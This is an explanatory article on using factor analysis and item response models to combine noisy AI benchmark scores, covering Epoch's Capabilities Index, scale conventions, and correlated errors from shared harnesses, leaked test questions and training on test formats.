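# Extracting a capability factor from several noisy AI evaluation scores when their errors may be correlated

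## One capability behind several test scores

Factor analysis is a family of statistical methods that combine several imperfect measurements to estimate a quantity that cannot be observed directly. Psychologists developed it to study intelligence. In AI evaluation, the measurements are mostly benchmark scores. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and a model's score is usually the percentage of tasks it gets right. The unobserved quantity is whatever capability the benchmarks measure in common. Evaluators want to estimate it because any single benchmark is narrow and somewhat noisy, and two benchmarks can rank the same models differently.

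OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the September 2026 announcement of that AI model, contains a clear case. GPT-6 Astra came first by almost ten points on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions from many academic fields, it came last of the four AI models for which OpenAI gives both scores. OpenAI's competitor Anthropic makes the other three. The last two columns below are simple arithmetic on the first two.

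| AI model | FrontierMath Tier 4 | Humanity's Last Exam (with tools) | Plain average | Average after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.6 | 57.2 | 77.4 | −0.22 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.8 | 65.0 | 76.4 | 0.50 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 87.8 | 63.8 | 75.8 | 0.30 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 73.2 | 63.6 | 68.4 | −0.57 |

The plain average puts GPT-6 Astra first. But the FrontierMath scores range over 24 points and the Exam scores over only 8, so FrontierMath largely determines that average. Rescaling both benchmarks to a mean of 0 and an equal spread puts Claude Fable 5.1 first and GPT-6 Astra third. OpenAI's table also includes the Intelligence Index from the firm Artificial Analysis, which combines a larger set of evaluations. GPT-6 Astra is last of the four on that index, with 61.2 against 65.7 for Claude Fable 5.1. These rankings differ because the methods differ, not because anyone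 miscalculated, so an evaluator who prefers one method should explain what quantity its combined score estimates.

The variance of a benchmark's scores is their average squared distance from their mean. The covariance of two benchmarks is the average, over AI models, of the product of each model's signed distances from the two benchmark means. It is positive when AI models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the other. Correlation is the covariance divided by the square root of the product of the two variances, which puts it on a scale from −1 to 1. The correlation is −0.64 for the four AI models above, but four models, all near the frontier, are far too few to support any conclusion.

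### The one-factor model

The simplest account of a combined score is the one-factor model. It has one equation for each benchmark:

score_i = intercept_i + loading_i × factor + error_i

The score on benchmark *i* is an indicator, an observed but imperfect measure of an unobserved quantity called the factor, or latent factor. Each AI model has one factor value, which enters every benchmark's equation. The intercept is the expected score of an AI model whose factor value is zero, so an easy benchmark has a high intercept. The loading is how much the expected score changes when the factor rises by one unit. The error is the part of the score that the intercept and the factor don't account for.

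Widaman and Revelle (2022), in *Thinking thrice about sum scores, and then some more about measurement*, present this equation and its assumptions. The factor has mean 0 and variance 1, a convention that sets its zero point and unit. The errors average zero and are uncorrelated with the factor and with one another. Nearly all the difficulty in the subject comes from assuming that the errors are uncorrelated with one another.

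Four imaginary benchmarks, A, B, C and D, are each standardised to mean 0 and variance 1, and have loadings of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. The square of a loading is the share of a benchmark's variance that comes from the factor. For A this is 0.81, which leaves 0.19 for error, and for C it is 0.49, which leaves 0.51. Multiplying the equations for A and B together and averaging over AI models gives their covariance. The product has four terms. One averages to 0.9 × 0.8 × the variance of the factor, which is 1. Two others pair the factor with an error and the last pairs the two errors, and we assume all three average zero. The covariance is therefore 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, which is also the correlation because both benchmarks have variance 1. With independent errors, the correlation of any two benchmarks is the product of their loadings, so A and C correlate at 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, and B and C at 0.8 ×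 0.7 = 0.56.

The word "error" is a little misleading, because it covers luck in a particular run, mistakes in an answer key, and also any real skill that one benchmark requires and the others do not. Suppose that only benchmark A requires an AI model to read circuit diagrams. A model that reads them well will beat its predicted score on A every time, and the surplus counts as part of A's error even though nothing went wrong in the measurement. Whether a skill counts as error therefore depends partly on which other benchmarks are in the set. If benchmark B also required reading circuit diagrams, the same skill would affect both scores, and their errors would no longer be independent.

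### Spearman's observation

Charles Spearman, an English psychologist, supplied both the observation behind the model and an early example of this complication. In 1904 he compared preparatory-school boys' standing in classics, French, English and mathematics with their musical talent and how finely they could distinguish pitches. All fifteen correlations among these six measures were positive, from 0.83 between classics and French down to 0.40 between music and pitch. The columns of the correlation table were also nearly proportional to one another, a pattern he called a hierarchy. One factor with independent errors produces exact proportionality. In the running example, A correlates with C and D at 0.63 and 0.54, and B correlates with them at 0.56 and 0.48. The ratio is 9 to 8 in both cases because it equals the ratio of A's loading to B's.

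Spearman attributed the pattern to "some common fundamental Function (or group of Functions)". After correcting for errors of observation, he put the common factor's share in music at 49 per cent; the other 51 per cent was specific to music, not noise. For classics the split was 99 to 1. The element common to two Latin exercises correlated at only 0.86 with the element common to two French ones, so the exercises in each language shared something specific to that language, beyond the general factor. His samples were small (some of the correlations rest on 22 boys), but the positive correlations have been found again in many later sets of mental tests. Economists later used latent factors to estimate national output from several imperfect statistics.

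### The factor and the plain average

If all the indicators reflect one factor, their average will track it, and choosing better weights may add little. With A, B and C, a plain sum correlates with the factor at 0.92. The best possible weights favour indicators with high loadings and small errors. They give A about 3.5 times and B about 1.6 times the weight of C, which raises the correlation to 0.94. The weighted sum is called a factor score, and it estimates the latent factor for one AI model.

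Some researchers defend the plain sum for that reason and for others. Widaman and Revelle point out that factor weights depend on the particular sample, whereas a sum computed the same way in every study can be compared directly between studies. They were answering McNeish and Wolf, who argued that anyone who uses a sum tacitly accepts a very restrictive factor model. *Recognize the Value of the Sum Score, Psychometrics’ Greatest Accomplishment* (2024) also rejects that argument, on the grounds that equal loadings are sufficient but not necessary to justify a plain sum, and that a sum can be a useful summary even when there is no factor.

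This seems right. Unlike an average, which is only a procedure for combining scores, the one-factor model is a hypothesis about why the scores move together. Data can refute it, for instance if the correlations are far from proportional. The model also estimates the size of each benchmark's error, which an evaluator can use to work out how uncertain the combined score is. These are good reasons to use the model, provided its assumptions hold.

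### A cause or a summary

Even if the model fits, the factor may not exist in the sense that temperature exists. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* (van der Maas, Kan and colleagues, 2017) contrasts two cases in which the mathematics can look alike. Factor-analysing readings from several mediocre thermometers in many places will recover temperature, which causes the readings. An economic index also summarises many correlated figures, but it does not cause companies to prosper.

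In 1927, Spearman proposed that general intelligence, or *g*, is a stable trait that gives rise to test scores, and the idea went largely unchallenged for decades (Marsman and Rhemtulla, 2022, *Guest Editors’ Introduction to The Special Issue “Network Psychometrics in Action”*). The best evidence for it goes beyond the correlations within one set of tests. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, cites work in which independently constructed sets of tests yielded general factors that correlated above 0.95 with each other, as well as evidence that *g* predicts job performance and educational attainment. Such consistency would be unlikely if *g* were only an arbitrary summary of whichever tests were chosen.

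The psychologist Godfrey Thomson used dice to make an early objection. In *A Hierarchy without a General Factor* (Thomson, 1916), a "test" is a handful of dice and the score is their total. Two tests that share dice have correlated scores, because the shared dice count towards both totals. For example, a test of 20 dice and a test of 21 that share 5 correlate at 5/√(20 × 21), or 0.24. Thomson designed ten tests out of 145 dice. Of these, 109 belonged to a single test each and 36 were shared by several, but no die entered more than five tests, so nothing resembled a general factor. He then compared the correlations with those of ten tests that all shared 19 dice. The average difference was 0.016, and he estimated that an experimenter would need over a thousand test-takers even to begin telling the two designs apart. When he and his students threw the dice for 36 imaginary boys, the scores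 met Spearman's criterion for a general factor.

Thomson had arranged the overlaps by hand, and he concluded only that the correlations could not settle whether general ability exists, warning against inferring that it doesn't. He later went further and proposed that the mind contains a large pool of elementary "bonds" and that each test draws on a random fraction of them. Two tests that draw on fractions *p* and *q* then correlate at √(*pq*). This theory can reproduce the running example, since if A uses 81 per cent of the bonds, B 64 per cent and C 49 per cent, the correlations are 0.72, 0.63 and 0.56.

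Tredoux (2025), in *A Gaggle of g's*, sees that agreement as the flaw. He argues that a bond that can help with any test is already part of general ability, so Thomson has divided *g* into parts and renamed them. This is a strong objection to the random-pool model, but a weaker one to the 1916 dice model, in which no die could contribute to more than half the tests.

Mutualism is a more radical alternative, because it needs no shared ingredients. In the version of van der Maas and colleagues, a person's abilities grow over time, each towards a limit of its own, and growth in one helps growth in the others. Once growth stops, each ability equals its own limit plus a small contribution from every other ability:

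ability_i = limit_i + *c* × (sum of the other abilities)

where *c* is the strength of the help, here the same for every pair. The limits are uncorrelated across people. Yet someone with a high limit for vocabulary ends up somewhat better at everything, and so the abilities correlate positively. With equal interactions the pattern of variances and covariances is exactly that of a one-factor model with equal loadings, so no quantity of test scores from fully developed people could separate the two. Other evidence might. *Why Do Bi-Factor Models Outperform Higher-Order g Factor Models?* (2024) cites findings that a growing vocabulary improves reasoning about visual patterns, and the reverse. On the other side, van der Maas and colleagues report an objection from Gignac that *g* is already stable at about age three, when mutual help has had little time to work; they dispute its premise.

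Positive correlations among test scores don't guarantee that a single factor fits them. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) found largely positive correlations among the scores of 29 language models, but three factors described the scores better than one. Van Bork and colleagues, quoted in *Investigating the Dimensionality of Early Numeracy* (2021), claim that any data set with all-positive correlations will necessarily support a general-factor model, whether or not such a factor exists. That claim is too strong if "support" means that a single factor fits.

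The rival explanations are different for AI models. Krakauer distinguishes the statistical regularity, which he calls psychometric *g*, from a single capacity that causes it, which he calls psychological *g*. A shared mechanism, such as the common architecture of language models, would bring benchmark correlations closer to psychological *g*. But AI models also train on overlapping text, and later models are better than earlier ones at almost everything, which would make unrelated skills correlate. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found that the dominant factor in a large collection of scores appeared to be a proxy for model size. Size may well cause high scores, but it is not an ability, and two models of equal size can differ in what they can do.

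Whether the factor causes the scores or only summarizes them matters most when someone uses the factor score. If a single ability causes the scores, the factor score should help predict performance on new tasks that draw on that ability, and swapping one good benchmark for another should change little. If the factor is only a summary, it describes the chosen benchmarks, and a different set may yield a different quantity. A good fit alone does not show that a single ability causes the scores.

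Under either reading, the evaluator sees the scores and their correlations but not the loadings or the errors. Can those data determine the factor, or would quite different loadings and errors reproduce them equally well? The errors may also be correlated. Suppose that A and B draw on the same web pages and that some AI models saw those pages in training, which gives the errors of A and B a covariance of 0.10. The correlation between A and B is then 0.82 instead of 0.72, and the evaluator cannot tell from that figure how much of it comes from capability.

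## Preparing the scores and choosing the measurement equation

A correlation such as the 0.82 between A and B comes from a table with one row for each AI model and one column for each benchmark. Before any fitting, the evaluator has to decide what belongs in that table and which equation links a score to capability, and both decisions affect the result.

### The score table

Many AI models now have several effort settings, which control how much they reason before answering. An evaluator can give each setting its own row or combine the settings into one row per model. Separate rows show how much the extra reasoning helps, but rows from the same model are closely related, so they are not independent evidence.

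Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into a single number for each AI model. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* explains that each model has one row, which holds its highest score on each benchmark across effort settings and hosting companies. This is reasonable if the aim is to measure the most a model can do, but the highest of several noisy scores tends to be too high. If four settings are equally good and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 3 points, the best of the four will be about 3 points too high on average, whereas the score of a model with a single setting will not be biased upward in this way.

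For the columns, Epoch AI looks for benchmarks that are diverse, economically valuable, unsaturated and widely used. It leaves out chess-style ratings because its equation needs scores between 0 and 1. It also rescales some columns. Random guessing on a four-option test earns 25%, so Epoch rescales 25% to zero, and a raw score of 62.5% becomes 50%. If a benchmark has a known share of faulty questions, Epoch rescales the highest attainable score to 100%. The first version of FrontierMath Tier 4 had an error rate of 40%, so an AI model that scored 30% was halfway to the attainable maximum of 60%.

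Most of the table is empty. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) introduced the method behind the index in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, using 179 AI models and 38 benchmarks. They had 1,324 of the 6,802 possible scores. They dropped every model with three or fewer scores, because a model with many scores helps to show how the benchmarks compare with one another. A looser rule gave similar results overall but put more models in surprising positions. The current rule is stricter and requires a model to have at least four scores between 10% and 90% after rescaling, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*. A model that qualifies keeps all its scores, including those outside that range.

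Missing scores need not bias the results. Evaluators rarely run a hard new benchmark on an old, weak AI model, but the fit can account for this because it estimates both the AI model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty. Missing scores do cause bias when a score's error affects whether it is published. Suppose an AI model has an average factor value of 0, and its developer publishes its score on benchmark C only if the score beats the one-factor prediction. C has a loading of 0.7 and an error variance of 0.51. If the errors are normally distributed, the published score will average 0.57 instead of 0. An evaluator who takes that score at face value will infer a factor value of 0.57 / 0.7, or about 0.8. If the developer applies the same policy to every benchmark, all the AI model's published scores will tend to be too high together, which looks the same as higher capability.

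Of the 59 benchmarks in the current index, 14 rely on scores that developers reported. These are mostly older tests, such as MMLU and GSM8K. Epoch AI accepts that developers may pick flattering results, and also uses its own evaluations and independent leaderboards, which publish scores whether or not they are flattering. On its own benchmarks, Epoch AI runs most AI models several times, for instance 16 times on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Repetition averages out random variation between runs, but doesn't correct for a prompt that suits one model better than another. Artificial Analysis' *Capability Indexes Methodology* describes indexes for particular professions in which the firm runs every component benchmark itself, which avoids selective reporting by developers. The firm also sets the weights in advance, according to how often each capability comes up in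 real work, so these indexes don't estimate a latent factor.

Ho and colleagues checked for inflated scores. They called a benchmark "optimized-for" if a leading developer had ever reported a result on it, and compared 9 such benchmarks with 10 others, all created in 2024 or later. Estimated capabilities were 0.12 units higher on the first group, about a fifth of a year's progress at the paper's average rate. Random divisions of the benchmarks often produced gaps nearly as large (the p-values ranged from 0.10 to 0.37), so the difference could easily be due to chance. This result is only mildly reassuring, because a test with 19 benchmarks could miss a moderate effect. The test also classifies whole benchmarks rather than individual scores, so it would be unlikely to detect a developer publishing its good GPQA results and withholding its bad ones.

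### Three measurement equations

The one-factor equation of the running example models the score as a linear function of the factor. That works well enough if every score lies in the middle of the range, but a straight line can't show scores leveling off when a benchmark has no harder questions left. For a benchmark with an intercept of 60% and a loading of 20 points, the equation predicts 100% for an AI model whose factor value is 2 and 120% for one at 3.

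One remedy is to transform the scores first. The odds of success are the share of right answers divided by the share of wrong ones, and the logit is the natural logarithm of the odds:

logit(score) = ln(score / (1 − score))

A score of 50% has a logit of 0, 73% has a logit of 1, 88% of 2 and 98% of almost 4. The second measurement equation is linear in the logit:

logit(score) = intercept + loading × factor + error

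The running example carries over if we read A, B, C and D as standardised logits. Standard factor analysis and the usual Kalman filter still apply, because the measurement equation stays linear, as both require. But the logit magnifies small differences near 0% and 100%. On a 200-question benchmark, going from 99% to 99.5% takes one more right answer, yet it raises the logit by 0.7, as much as going from 50% to 67%. A perfect score has an infinite logit, so the evaluator has to replace it with a slightly lower score, and the choice of replacement can matter a good deal.

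Epoch's equation is the third:

score = sigmoid(slope_b × (capability_m − difficulty_b))

Here *m* is the AI model and *b* the benchmark. The sigmoid is the S-shaped curve 1 / (1 + e^−x), the inverse of the logit. An AI model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and the slope determines how quickly the score rises around that point. The approach comes from item response theory, a branch of educational testing that compares students who sat different exams. It is normally applied to single questions, but Epoch applies the curve to whole benchmarks because results on single questions are often unavailable.

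The second and third equations describe the same average curve. Multiplying out the bracket gives slope × capability − slope × difficulty, so the slope is the loading and −slope × difficulty is the intercept. The equations differ in where the error enters. The logit equation applies an error of constant size to the logit, so a chance difference of half a point at 99% can count as much as a large difference at 50%. Epoch's equation applies the error to the score itself, so half a point counts the same at 99% as at 50%. The logit equation is convenient when few scores are near the limits. Epoch's S-curve seems the better choice for a table that mixes saturated old benchmarks with very hard new ones.

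### Why extreme scores carry little information

Two benchmarks in the current index have the same estimated difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes. ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles, has a slope of 0.21. WeirdML, which tests machine-learning programming on unusual problems, has a slope of 0.08. For an AI model at 150 on the index, 0.21 × (150 − 145.4) = 0.97, and the sigmoid of 0.97 gives a predicted ARC-AGI score of about 72%. The same calculation gives 59% on WeirdML.

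| Capability on the index | Expected ARC-AGI score | Expected WeirdML score |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 25% | 39% |
| 150 | 72% | 59% |
| 164 | 98.0% | 82% |
| 174 | 99.8% | 91% |

The first two rows are Epoch's figures, and the last two apply the same formula to the scores of real AI models. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 164, and Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report a record of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026. A ten-point gap on the index corresponds to 47 percentage points on ARC-AGI between 140 and 150, but to less than two between 164 and 174. WeirdML has a gentler slope, so the two Claude models still differ by about nine percentage points on it.

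The steepness of the curve at an expected score *p* is slope × *p* × (1 − *p*). On ARC-AGI this is about 5.3 percentage points per index point when *p* is 50%, and only 0.4 when *p* is 98%. Random error also shrinks near 0% and 100%, but more slowly. Epoch assumes that its standard deviation is proportional to the square root of *p* × (1 − *p*), so a standard deviation of 3 percentage points at 50% becomes 0.84 at 98%. Dividing this by the steepness gives the standard error of a capability estimate based on a single score, which is about 0.6 index points at 50% and about 2 at 98%. Matching the precision of one score at 50% would take roughly 13 scores at 98% with independent errors.

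Benchmarks that are too hard have the same problem, because scores near zero show that a benchmark is hard but give little information about how hard it is. Ho and colleagues suspect that their fit overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because almost no AI model in their data had yet scored well on them.

### Comparing AI models that never took the same test

Developers rarely run old benchmarks on new AI models or new benchmarks on old models. The S-curve can still be used to compare old and new models if other models link them through shared benchmarks. For example, suppose an easy benchmark and a hard one both have slope 1, and the easy one's difficulty is set to zero.

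| AI model | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark | Inferred capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 50% | not run | 0 |
| Middle | 88% | 27% | 2 |
| New | not run | 73% | 4 |

The old model scores 50% on the easy benchmark, so its capability equals that benchmark's difficulty, which is 0. The middle model scores 88% on the easy benchmark, a logit of 2, so its capability is 2. It scores 27% on the hard benchmark, a logit of −1, so that benchmark's difficulty is one unit above the model's capability, at 3. The new model scores 73% on the hard benchmark, a logit of 1, so its capability is 4. The new and old models are therefore four units apart, although they took no test in common. The equation also predicts that the new model would score 98% on the easy benchmark, which anyone with access to the model could check.

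The example took the slopes as known. If the hard benchmark's slope were 2 instead of 1, the middle model's 27% would put the benchmark's difficulty at 2.5, and the new model's capability would come out at 3 instead of 4. Overlap between the benchmarks matters so much because distinguishing these cases takes a second connecting model with a different capability. For example, a model at 1 should score 12% on the hard benchmark if the slope is 1, and 5% if it is 2. An error in the hard benchmark's difficulty also shifts the capability estimates of all AI models that took only that benchmark by the same amount.

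Ho and colleagues estimate all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together by minimising the sum of squared differences between actual and predicted scores. This means estimating 253 parameters, or about one for every five scores. To discourage extreme values, they add a regularisation term, with a weight of 0.1, that grows with the squares of the parameters. Without such a penalty, the estimated capability of an AI model with near-perfect scores on everything it took could grow without limit.

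The predictions matched the data fairly well, accounting for an average of 81% of the variance on benchmarks with more than 40 scores. Claude models did better than predicted on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which involves images, so a single number did not fully capture their specialisation.

The paper acknowledges that using whole benchmarks also makes the fit depend on how they are divided. Splitting a benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty roughly doubles its influence without adding information, because the fit treats the halves as two benchmarks. The halves would also share any peculiarities of the original.

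The paper's error bars are hard to interpret. For each AI model, Ho and colleagues changed the estimated capability until the total misfit rose by 5%, and drew the bar to that distance. The bars show how tightly the data constrain each estimate, but the 5% threshold was a choice and doesn't correspond to a probability. Epoch has since replaced this procedure with a Bayesian one, which starts with a range of possible values for every parameter and uses the scores to infer which are plausible. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) lists better-justified uncertainty estimates as a reason for the change.

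The current method keeps the S-curve and models each score with a beta distribution, which only allows values between 0 and 1. Each benchmark has its own amount of noise. The fit starts with wide, flat ranges for capabilities and difficulties, and it estimates a common spread for the slopes from the data. Epoch publishes the average plausible capability for each AI model, with an interval that should contain the true value with 90% probability. The index now covers 264 AI models released since 2023. Because every fit uses all the data, a model's value can shift slightly when Epoch adds scores for other models.

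These intervals don't account for the possibility that the equation is wrong. Like the simple one-factor model, the fit treats errors on different benchmarks as independent, given an AI model's capability and the benchmark parameters. If A and B share an error, the Bayesian calculation will count their agreement as two independent pieces of evidence about capability, and the interval will probably be too narrow.

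### Choosing a zero and a unit

The S-curve depends only on the difference between capability and difficulty, multiplied by the slope. Adding 10 to every capability and difficulty therefore leaves the expected scores unchanged, as does dividing them all by 10 and multiplying every slope by 10. In the ARC-AGI example above, an evaluator could subtract 145.4 from every capability and difficulty, divide the results by 10 and multiply every slope by 10. The AI model's capability becomes 0.46, the benchmark's difficulty 0 and its slope 2.1, and the expected score is still 72%. Because both sets of numbers give the same expected scores, no amount of data could distinguish between them.

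Ho and colleagues fixed the scale by convention, setting the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reasoning, to 0 and its slope to 1. The positive slope also fixes the scale's direction, which would otherwise be arbitrary because reversing the signs of all the slopes, capabilities and difficulties would not change the predictions. On this scale, GPT-5 had a capability of 2.65 and the original GPT-4 had 1.60. The current index instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150. These two models therefore have no error bars, and every other model's interval describes its position relative to them.

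The running example's convention, a factor with mean 0 and variance 1, is convenient for a fixed table but awkward for a growing one, because every strong new release raises the mean and lowers the other models' values. Fixing the factor values of two AI models avoids this. Under any of these conventions, ratios between factor values are meaningless because they depend on where zero is set. GPT-5's 150 is 15% more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 130, but that doesn't mean GPT-5 is 15% more capable.

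### Whether equal steps mean equal progress

Shifting the scale or changing its unit still leaves the relative size of gaps intact. The old, middle and new models above sit at 0, 2 and 4, and the two gaps stay equal whatever the unit. But a more drastic change is possible. Replace each capability and difficulty by e raised to that power. The models move to 1, 7.4 and 54.6, and the two benchmarks to 1 and 20.1. With a slope of 1, the S-curve then turns into a different equation:

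score = capability / (capability + difficulty)

The new model's expected score on the hard benchmark is 54.6 / (54.6 + 20.1), or 73%, as before, and every other prediction is also unchanged. But the second gap is now more than seven times as large as the first, so the same data would look like steady progress on the first scale and a sharp acceleration on the second.

The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* builds a broader objection on this point, arguing that the S-curve determines the size of the steps, much as IQ tests are designed to make scores fit a bell curve. The data don't single out the S-curve either. Ho and colleagues tried a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, which explained 86.8% of the variance in scores, compared with 86.4% for the S-curve. But the two space scores differently. On a benchmark with slope 1, the S-curve makes the step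 from 50% to 73% the same size as the step from 73% to 88%, while the straight line makes the first step about 1.5 times as long as the second.

The essay treats this as the smaller problem, since any sensible curve would give much the same broad picture. The larger problem, according to the essay, is that AI models and benchmarks change together. If scores rise faster, the models may be improving faster, or the new benchmarks may have steeper slopes. These explanations can be separated only by assuming that every benchmark follows the same curve apart from a shift and a stretch. Without that assumption, the data establish little beyond the order of the AI models. The ambiguity matters in practice, because the essay estimates that benchmarks released since 2024 have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as earlier ones, or about twice as steep without regularisation.

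Epoch AI, by contrast, describes the scale as linear, and says that in theory a jump from 100 to 110 should be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150. That claim is stronger than the equation can support. The equation implies that a ten-point increase anywhere on the index multiplies the odds of success by about 8 on ARC-AGI and by about 2.2 on WeirdML. This can be tested against scores on each benchmark, but it concerns only the odds of answering benchmark questions correctly. No choice of curve can settle whether the same increase is equally valuable, or equally hard to achieve, across the scale.

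The objection matters most for claims about speed, such as Epoch's estimate that progress has been faster since 2024. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, reports a similar finding from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI capabilities, that Anthropic's progress on the index has been about twice as fast since October 2025 as before. "Twice as fast" has no meaning unless a point on the index is the same size in both periods. Such claims are still useful as statements about the index under its usual curve, though it would be sensible to check whether they hold under another plausible curve.

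Predictions are more reliable, because they stay the same however we stretch the scale. Ho and colleagues tested how well capability predicts METR's time horizons, which measure how long a task, in human working time, an AI model can complete at a given success rate. They fitted a line relating capability to the logarithm of the time horizon on about 60% of the AI models and checked it on the rest. Capability accounted for 85% of the variance, compared with 75% for the logit of GPQA Diamond and a median of 62% for the 18 single benchmarks with enough data. FrontierMath accounted for 97%, but on only about ten models. This is decent evidence that the combined estimate carries information beyond a typical single benchmark. The test can't be repeated in the same form on the current index, because METR's time horizons are now one of its inputs.

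The order of the AI models also stays the same however the scale is stretched, but it can change with the choice of benchmarks. Lee puts GPT-6 Astra ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 on the overall index, by 166 to 164. On software engineering benchmarks alone, Claude Fable 5.1 leads by 167 to 164.

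## Listing the errors that benchmarks share

The one-factor model and Epoch's S-curve both assume that errors on different benchmarks are independent. An evaluator can question that assumption by listing every cause other than capability that could move two scores together. It's better to make this list before fitting a model, when it has to be based on how people built and ran the benchmarks. After a fit, it's easy to invent an explanation for any pair of benchmarks that fits badly.

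### Three layers of error

A benchmark's questions are a sample of those its designers could have written. If an AI model would get half of all such questions right, its score on 50 of them will typically miss 50% by about 7 points, and its score on 300 by about 3, an error called sampling noise. Two benchmarks with different questions have separate sampling noise, so it doesn't make their errors correlated.

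Benchmarks with questions in common are an exception. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, dropped SWE-bench Verified Mini from their data before comparing their ranking with results on SWE-bench Verified, because Mini is a subset of Verified. If one benchmark consists of 50 of another's 500 questions, the formula for Thomson's dice gives a correlation of 50/√(50 × 500), or 0.32, between the errors that the choice of questions causes in the two scores.

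Other faults affect one whole benchmark but no others. An answer key may follow an outdated convention, or the questions may all need a special skill, such as reading circuit diagrams. Adding questions of the same kind doesn't reduce the resulting error, since the new ones have the same fault. But these faults don't make the errors of different benchmarks correlated.

A shared error has a cause that affects two or more benchmarks. It correlates their errors only if it affects some AI models more than others. For example, software that lowers every model's score by five points on both A and B lowers the two intercepts but leaves the covariance unchanged. If the software instead lowers only some models' scores, by ten points on both benchmarks, the two errors vary together across models.

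Hardy and colleagues' data from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard allow a comparison of the three layers. The leaderboard covers nine benchmarks of agentic tasks, in which an AI model works through many steps with tools such as a web browser. An evaluation harness, which consists of software, prompts, tools and settings, connects the model to the task. The data include 29,923 attempts by 54 models through 13 harnesses. The fit splits the log-odds of success into contributions from the model, the task, the benchmark, the harness and their combinations, and estimates how much each contribution varies. The table below applies those estimates to benchmarks of 50 tasks each, all run through the same harness.

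| Source of variance in a model's result | One benchmark | Average of nine |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between models that persist everywhere | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Sampling noise | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| Errors confined to one benchmark | 0.57 | 0.06 |
| Error shared through the harness | 0.13 | 0.13 |

With a single benchmark, the errors specific to it are by far the largest. Averaging nine benchmarks divides those errors and the sampling noise by nine, but the error from the common harness doesn't shrink and ends up larger than the other two combined. The estimate of 0.13 for the harness error is quite uncertain, with a 95% interval from almost zero to 0.37, because 11 of the 13 harnesses ran on only one benchmark. The 0.61 attributed to capability also includes any model-specific error that recurs on all nine benchmarks, for example from leaked questions in a model's training data.

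Adding more questions therefore does little to reduce any error except sampling noise. Hardy and colleagues measure the reliability of a ranking by the share of variance that reflects lasting differences between models. They estimate that adding unlimited tasks of the same kind would raise reliability by at most 0.10 on any of the nine benchmarks. On Online-Mind2Web, a set of web-browsing tasks, it would rise from 0.148 to 0.153.

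### Leaked test questions

Developers train AI models largely on web text, which may include benchmark questions and their answers. A model trained on them can recall an answer instead of working it out. *BAITBENCH* (2026) describes several ways besides direct copying that benchmark material can enter training data. A filter that looks for identical text misses paraphrased questions and may also miss training sets derived from the benchmark.

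The developer may not notice a leak because, as *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) points out, the usual training measurements look the same whether a model has improved or has merely seen the test. Detecting a leak takes an additional test, such as a withheld version of the benchmark or questions written after the developer finished collecting data.

Leaked questions can give two benchmarks a shared error if the same AI models were trained on questions from both. That could happen if both benchmarks drew on one website or if one training set contains material from both. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes a check that compared all 1,535 tasks in one training set with 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks, looking for identical passages, near-duplicates and similar meaning. The benchmarks ranged from school arithmetic to command-line work and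 airline customer service, so a training set that failed such a check could raise scores on tests that seem unrelated.

How large would a leak have to be to give A and B an error covariance of 0.10? Suppose that a share *q* of the AI models saw the leaked pages, regardless of their capability, and that this raised their scores by gain_A and gain_B. The error covariance is then

covariance = *q* × (1 − *q*) × gain_A × gain_B

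If half the models were trained on the pages and gained 0.63 standard deviations on each benchmark, the covariance is 0.25 × 0.63 × 0.63, or about 0.10. For benchmarks whose scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, that is a gain of more than 9 points on each, so a covariance of 0.10 represents a fairly serious leak. If every model was trained on the pages and gained equally, *q* is 1 and the covariance is zero, although both benchmarks look easier than they are.

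To measure this covariance directly, an evaluator would need a withheld version of each benchmark. They could then subtract each model's withheld score from its public score and check whether the models with a surplus on A also have one on B. Ho and colleagues compared benchmarks that developers had optimised for with other benchmarks, but they averaged over whole groups of benchmarks, so their results can't be used for this check.

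### Training aimed at a test format

Even without leaked questions, a developer can raise a score by training on material that resembles the test. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, called this "training on the test task" and stressed that it isn't malpractice. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, newer models seemed to score higher than older ones for the same amount of training computation. After Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues adjusted for training on the test task, old and new models followed the same trend, so the apparent gain in efficiency on MMLU came largely from that training.

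Practice with four-option questions should help a model on any four-option test, so preparation for one benchmark probably carries over to others with the same format. *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026) gives some idea of how far this happens. It compared 61 models on 24 benchmarks, and before each test every model received the same fine-tuning, which is further training on material for that benchmark. PaperNotes, a site that summarises research papers, reports that the average agreement between the benchmarks' rankings rose from 0.52 to 0.76. These figures are values of Kendall's tau, the share of model pairs that two benchmarks put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Ignoring ties, the benchmarks agreed on an average of 76% of pairs before the fine-tuning and 88% after it.

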